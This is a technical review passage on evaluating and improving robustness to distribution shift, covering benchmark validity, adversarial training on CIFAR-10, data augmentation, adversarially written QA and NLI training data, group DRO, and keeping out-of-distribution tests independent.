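Researchers use worst-group accuracy to rank training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. In published results for 22 methods, DFR was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different settings. Worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The top method can also change between comparisons on the same benchmark. In Bell and colleagues' own comparison, LISA came first on Waterbirds.

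They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- A model trained in the usual way does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They train one model in the usual way and another that gives small groups extra weight, then compare how probable each model considers the correct labels of the worst group:

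K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model)]

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K is 2.39 for the celebrity photographs, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is therefore less surprising. NICO++ is hard mainly for reasons other than shortcuts, so a method that removes shortcuts helps little there.

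ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI, a language test, met the first two but not the third. But Bell and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and some decisions look close. For the second requirement, they measured the standard deviation of the methods' scores, and ImageNetBG failed with 2.16 points while another benchmark passed with 2.96. Waterbirds tied for the best result on the third requirement, perhaps partly because the comparison included Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The researchers made Citybirds as a check, and its results naturally agree with those of the original.

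Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tried this on eight datasets, and it gave the best result on five, including one tie. But the wins were small, and one loss was nearly eight points. Average worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with this rule, 72.3% with the method that does best across the valid benchmarks, and 71.5% with the method that does best across all benchmarks. These results support dropping invalid benchmarks more than they support relying on the benchmark with the closest K.

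### Reporting and choosing models

An average over several shifts can hide a serious drop in performance on one of them. The PACS dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and researchers usually train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a separate score for each style.

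| Training method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| DynMoE | 89.0% | 81.2% | 98.9% | 71.7% | 85.2% |

DynMoE has the better average but is more than five points worse on sketches, and the reported uncertainty of each sketch score is below one point. Someone who needs to classify sketches would pick the worse model if they relied on the averages in the last column. Averaging over severities can also hide differences, since the rankings in CNS-Bench changed as the snow or the painting style got stronger. A report should therefore give a score for every shift at every severity alongside any average.

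Each score also needs a confidence interval that reflects how the tester collected the data. A park service that tests a model on a thousand photographs from five cameras learns little about how it will perform on a sixth, because photographs from one camera share its background and lighting. The tester can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole cameras instead of single photographs. When two models are tested on the same images, counting the images on which exactly one of them is right gives a more precise comparison than two separate intervals.

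Tuning on the OOD test set makes all of these figures too high. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings on 200 shifted images each, and every setting has a true OOD accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 76% on average, and the developer will report a six-point gain that is due to chance.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. The paper compared nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from that work that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

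Choosing a model by its ID accuracy avoids using the OOD test set for selection, but it picks the wrong model when higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. Choosing by accuracy on data from a separate source, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17, also leaves the test set unused and can avoid this error. This works well if the separate data differs from the training data in much the same way as the test data does, which a developer can't know beforehand. A developer with data from several spare hospitals can repeat the selection with a different hospital each time and check whether the same model is chosen.

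## Training on adversarial and shifted examples

Developers can also train on hard examples. If a classifier misses foxes in fog, adding foggy photographs to its training data will probably help it find them. This may not help it in snow or with a new camera, and foggy photographs will no longer test how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each example in the most harmful way allowed:

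minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over the training examples. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, which developers usually solve approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by repeating five steps.

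1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255, against the model's current parameters.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the parameters have changed.

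In step 3 they used a loss called TRADES, which is the loss on the original image plus β times the difference between the model's predictions for the original and attacked images. A larger β favours robustness over ordinary accuracy, and they set β to 5.

The attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. An ordinary iteration computes the model's output, a gradient that runs back towards the image and a gradient for the parameters, and these three parts take about the same amount of computation. An attack step needs only the first two, so ten steps take as much as 6.7 ordinary iterations. The final update uses both the original and the attacked images, which adds the equivalent of about two more iterations.

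### The CIFAR-10 record

On RobustBench, an ordinary network gets 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images right, but its robust accuracy at the usual limit is 0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71%, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. It still held the record in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

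Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the original network, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first because it compares models using AutoAttack alone.

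Bartoldson and colleagues found their training settings by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they added synthetic ones from image generators. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images of varying quality. One of their formulas is

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

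where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, of which B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the dataset became.

When the synthetic images are good, the formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computing power, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. The previous record holder used too large a network and too little data. With the same amount of computing power, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

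The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. These figures come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data and assume the same type of network and training, so they may not hold for a better method. Still, they are good evidence that simply scaling up the 2024 method will not solve the problem.

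### Attacked images that no longer show their label

The attacks fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to label these 2,629 attacked images and got about 64% of them right on average. If people also labeled all 7,371 of the other attacked images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who felt confident, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified were invalid. Some of these showed no clear object. In the other 39% of the invalid images, the network and most people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently changed what the picture showed. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%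 (7,371 of 9,273).

The usual limit of 8/255 is therefore slightly too large for CIFAR-10, at least when the target is a robust network. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. As defences improve, more of the remaining failures may be on images that also fool people, so measured robust accuracy can be too low as well as too high.

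The human figure is rough. It comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and it depends on the assumption that they would have made no mistakes on the images the network got right. They also mislabelled some of the unattacked images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of about 90% may be partly a coincidence.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

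Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. The table shows how much less accurate the robust models were, on average, on unaltered images. The third column includes only robust models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with the same architecture.

| Images and attack limit | Shortfall from the best ordinary model (points) | Shortfall from the same architecture (points) |
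|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The third column is closer to the accuracy lost through adversarial training, but it also reflects other differences between the models. Many of the robust models had extra training images that the ordinary ones lacked, and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary models trained with an older recipe. Both differences probably make the loss look smaller than it is. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, which may make the loss look larger. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

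Whether this loss of accuracy on unaltered images is worth accepting depends on how often someone attacks the model. If an attacker with full access alters a share q of the inputs, the ordinary RobustBench network would be right on 94.78 × (1 − q) percent of all inputs, and the record network on 93.68 − 19.97q percent. The record network does better once q is above about 1.5%. The threshold rises to about 7% if the alternative is the best ordinary model, which has 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images and presumably none under attack.

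### Kinds of perturbation not used in training

A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is not guaranteed to resist other changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that training against one kind of perturbation can make a network more vulnerable to another, and proved that this trade-off must exist in a simple statistical model. When they trained networks on handwritten digits against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, robust accuracy was still only 50%, partly because the networks had learned to mask their gradients.

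*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) describes a broader test on 100 ImageNet classes, with 32 attacks of five types: attacks bounded by the same three norms, elastic stretching and JPEG compression. Training against elastic stretching carried over poorly to the other types and sometimes reduced robustness to them.

Training on some kinds of perturbation also improves robustness to others. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), removing ℓ2 attacks from a network's training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks lowered its robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by only 2%. An ℓ2 limit is in some ways a compromise between the other two, so training on those may have provided most of the robustness to ℓ2 attacks. Every CIFAR-10 network in the study except the one trained only on ℓ1 attacks also became somewhat more robust to common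 corruptions.

These are small networks from 2019, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described visual robustness as "largely unsolved" in vision-language models.

### Random augmentations and corruptions

To prepare a model for corruptions such as blur and noise, developers can make random changes to the training pictures instead of using an attack. This method, called data augmentation, takes much less computation because it needs no extra gradients. A well-known example is *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which works in four steps.

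1. Make three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colours.
2. Apply each chain to the photograph and blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
4. Make a second version in the same way, and train on the original and both versions together.

If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the chains and m is the weight of the original, the new picture is

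x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + w₃T₃(x)]

An extra term in the loss penalises the model when its predictions for the three pictures differ. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the predicted probabilities and p̄ their average. The penalty is proportional to

⅓ [KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + KL(p₂ ‖ p̄) + KL(p₃ ‖ p̄)]

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only if the model gives the same answer, with the same confidence, for all three.

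AugMix excludes operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. It still lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error by about 12 points and slightly improved its accuracy on clean photographs.

Different operations can produce similar pictures, so leaving out the operations with the same names does not make the test independent. In *On Interaction between Data Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Image Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured how each augmentation and each corruption shifts a network's internal features on average. For each corruption, they then found the distance to the nearest augmentation in a random sample. Errors tended to be lower on corruptions that had a close match among the augmentations.

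They also built a new test from corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C's, and several augmentation methods helped less on it. A better ImageNet-C score can therefore reflect training pictures that happened to resemble the test rather than greater robustness to corruption in general. Training matched the test most closely when Li and colleagues fine-tuned on LAION-C, because they used the test's own distortions.

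### Training on questions written to fool a model

People who write questions to fool a model can produce a wider range of examples than a fixed set of operations can. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment to test whether such questions make better training data, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

The researchers showed workers 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and asked for five questions per passage, with the answers marked in the text. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a language model from 2020), and the third wrote questions without a model. In total, 741 people wrote questions. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong.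 Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then matched the amount of training data passage by passage. If workers had fooled BERT with two of their five questions on a passage, the first training set included those two. The second included two chosen at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included two random questions written without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. Three more sets, built the same way using ELECTRA's failures, had more than 14,500 each.

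Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set, ten times each. They tested the resulting models on three adversarial question sets collected by other researchers and on 12 datasets from a 2019 competition, which cover material such as news, film plots, school textbooks and biomedical research. The table shows the models' average exact-match scores (the percentage of answers that match the reference word for word) for the sets built from BERT's failures.

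| Fine-tuned model | Training questions | 3 adversarial sets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Written to fool BERT, random choice | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Written without a model | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Written to fool BERT, random choice | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
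| ELECTRA | Fooled BERT | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | Written to fool BERT, random choice | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Written without a model | 20.6 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on the adversarial test sets, most clearly for RoBERTa, and worsened them on the other sets. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets after training on ordinary questions. DROP, one of the 12, was written to fool a model, and RoBERTa scored about ten points higher on it after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

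Training only on successful attempts gave the worst results on the 12 datasets for all three models. One reason may be that keeping only the questions a model got wrong raises the share with incorrect reference answers, and workers checked only a fifth of the questions. Another possible reason is that the writers asked fewer questions about people and dates, probably because the models answered those well. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written to fool BERT required reasoning about numbers, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Because assignment was random, such differences can safely be attributed to the model's presence and the bonus.

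The harm was much smaller when the researchers added each set to the original training data, the 23,100 questions that the target models had learned from. RoBERTa then averaged 47.0 on the 12 datasets with the random adversarial questions and 47.7 with the ordinary ones, and it still scored about eight points higher on the adversarial sets when trained with the adversarial questions. BERT averaged nearly two points lower on the 12 datasets with the adversarial questions than with the ordinary ones.

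### Twenty rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a much smaller problem, with only ten paragraphs. The task was to decide whether a paragraph implied a given statement. Different workers wrote statements under three conditions: without a model, against a fixed RoBERTa, and against a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Each condition produced 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

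Eight experts wrote a separate test of 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, without using a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on statements written against the updated RoBERTa was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%.

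The later adversarial statements were longer, more varied and more complex, and they had fewer shortcuts. A model given only the statement, without the paragraph, labelled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones. But each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. The advantage was also smaller for a newer model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% when trained on the adversarial data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data.

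The two studies are compatible, partly because they cover different stages of collection. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 statements per paragraph. In Wallace and colleagues' early rounds, when they also had few examples, ordinary data was better too. Small adversarial sets may cover too few of the common cases.

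The two studies also used different tests. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new statements about familiar paragraphs. On two NLI datasets with other texts, the models from all three conditions performed about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore teach a model more about the material the writing covers, but neither study shows that this helps with unfamiliar material. The models are from 2019 and 2020, and nobody has repeated either experiment at this scale with a current model.

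### Choosing which failures to train on

Language models can now write adversarial examples, which removes most of the cost of paying people to write them. Developers then have more failures than they need and must choose among them. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that learns this choice with a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly receives a description of several options, picks some and observes the reward only for the ones it picked. The method repeats six steps.

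1. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, writes new NLI statements after seeing similar examples with each label.
2. The target model, a small RoBERTa trained on SNLI, labels them, and the program keeps the ones it gets wrong.
3. Three other language models check the labels, and the program drops any example on which they do not all agree with the intended label.
4. The program groups the remaining failures into clusters of similar examples, which might, for instance, all involve negation or numbers.
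5. The bandit sees a summary of each cluster, including its size and the target model's average loss on it, and decides which clusters to use.
6. The target model trains on a mixture of original and selected examples, and the bandit receives a reward.

The reward is

G = gain on a robustness validation set − β₁ × loss on ordinary validation data − β₂ × share of the data budget used

so the bandit learns to avoid clusters that make the target model forget the original task. The table compares it with simpler ways of choosing data, by accuracy in percent.

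| Added training data | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 75.04 | 54.67 |
| 685,000 generated examples not aimed at the model's failures | 89.42 | 77.07 | 57.61 |
| Randomly chosen clusters | 89.70 | 76.50 | 66.20 |
| Single failures, without clusters | 90.85 | 78.20 | 69.10 |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02 | 78.45 | 69.68 |
| Clusters chosen by the bandit | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

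The bandit itself added 1.6 to 2.5 points, the difference between the last two rows. Most of RoBERTa's 17-point gain on MultiNLI came from adding checked failures of any kind, since randomly chosen clusters already gave 11.5 points. Four other models in the study gained only 4.7 to 4.8 points on MultiNLI, and all of them, including one with 360 million parameters, started well above RoBERTa's 54.67%.

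There are reasons for caution about other figures too. Training on paraphrases, another baseline, gives 84.73% accuracy on SNLI in one comparison and 90.72% in another. The starting score of 75.04% on Adversarial NLI is surprisingly high for a small model trained only on SNLI, because the same comparison lists 57.87% for the far larger T5-XXL. The Adversarial NLI scores are therefore best compared only with each other. The table also does not show how much results vary between training runs, which matters for differences of about two points.

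### Groups and new domains

When the training data already contains the groups that a model does badly on, developers can change how much each group counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | g ]

At every step, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.5. The weights become 0.38 and 0.62, so the second group counts for more. Real runs use a much smaller η, which shifts the weights gradually.

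A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no training loss in any group for group DRO to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with limits on training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty. With default settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.0% to 76.9%.

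Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and its objective covers only changes in the groups' proportions. If a model's average loss is at most 0.3 on every group, it is at most 0.3 on any mixture of them. This bound may not hold for a group that was absent from training, or if the examples within a group change.

Developers nevertheless use such methods for new domains by treating each training hospital or camera as a group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included group DRO in DomainBed, the datasets and methods they compared in 2020. They gave every method the same network and the same number of randomly chosen settings, and none beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average.

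Later results are similar. Using the TableShift benchmark, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found that methods designed for domain shifts can narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they also lower in-distribution accuracy. In 2026, DynMoE slightly raised average accuracy on PACS but lowered accuracy on sketches.

Adding data from the setting missing from training has had larger effects. In Camelyon17, adding one slide from the new hospital raised accuracy there by about 12 points, and putting renditions into CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on them. If a developer can get even a little data from the place where the model will be used, doing so is probably more worthwhile than developing a new training method.

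### Keeping a test independent

Once a developer trains a model on slides from a new hospital, the other slides from that hospital are no longer out-of-distribution. Testing on them still measures how well the model does there, provided that no slide or patient appears in both the training and test sets, but the results are weak evidence of how well it will do at another hospital. Similarly, new foggy photographs are a fair test of a model trained on foggy photographs, but the score measures in-distribution performance.

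To measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of shift, a developer has to leave entire kinds out of training. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 55% of blurred photographs after ordinary training and 85% after training on blur, noise and fog. If it reaches only 60% on blur when trained on just noise and fog, then 5 points of the 30-point gain carry over to an unfamiliar corruption. The developer can repeat the test leaving out noise, then fog, and report each result along with the average.

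The kinds of change held out for testing must differ enough from those used in training. Holding out one type of random noise while training on another would be a weak test, and Mintun and colleagues' results show that even operations with different names can overlap. Holding out a whole family, such as every form of noise, is safer.

A test of unfamiliar computed attacks should use a different kind of perturbation, such as another norm or elastic stretching, as in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, not just a different search program. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with PGD and tested with AutoAttack, which makes the test stronger, but both attacks used the same ℓ∞ limit. For human-written data, the test should have different writers, passages and target model from the training data. Kaushik and colleagues came close to this by using adversarial sets that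 other researchers had collected.

Data used to choose settings can't also serve as the final test, even if the model never trains on it. The bandit's reward comes from validation examples, so the final test must use different ones, preferably of another kind. A developer therefore needs three separate groups of shifts for training, choosing settings and running a final test after all the choices are fixed. If only a few hospitals or corruption families are available, the developer can rotate them among the three groups and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, each time.

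If someone else pretrained the model on undisclosed data, testers can only use shifts that were unlikely to be in that data, such as photographs from a camera installed after training ended. After the final test, the developer may still want to add its examples to the training data because users benefit from the better model, but the next version will then need a new test.
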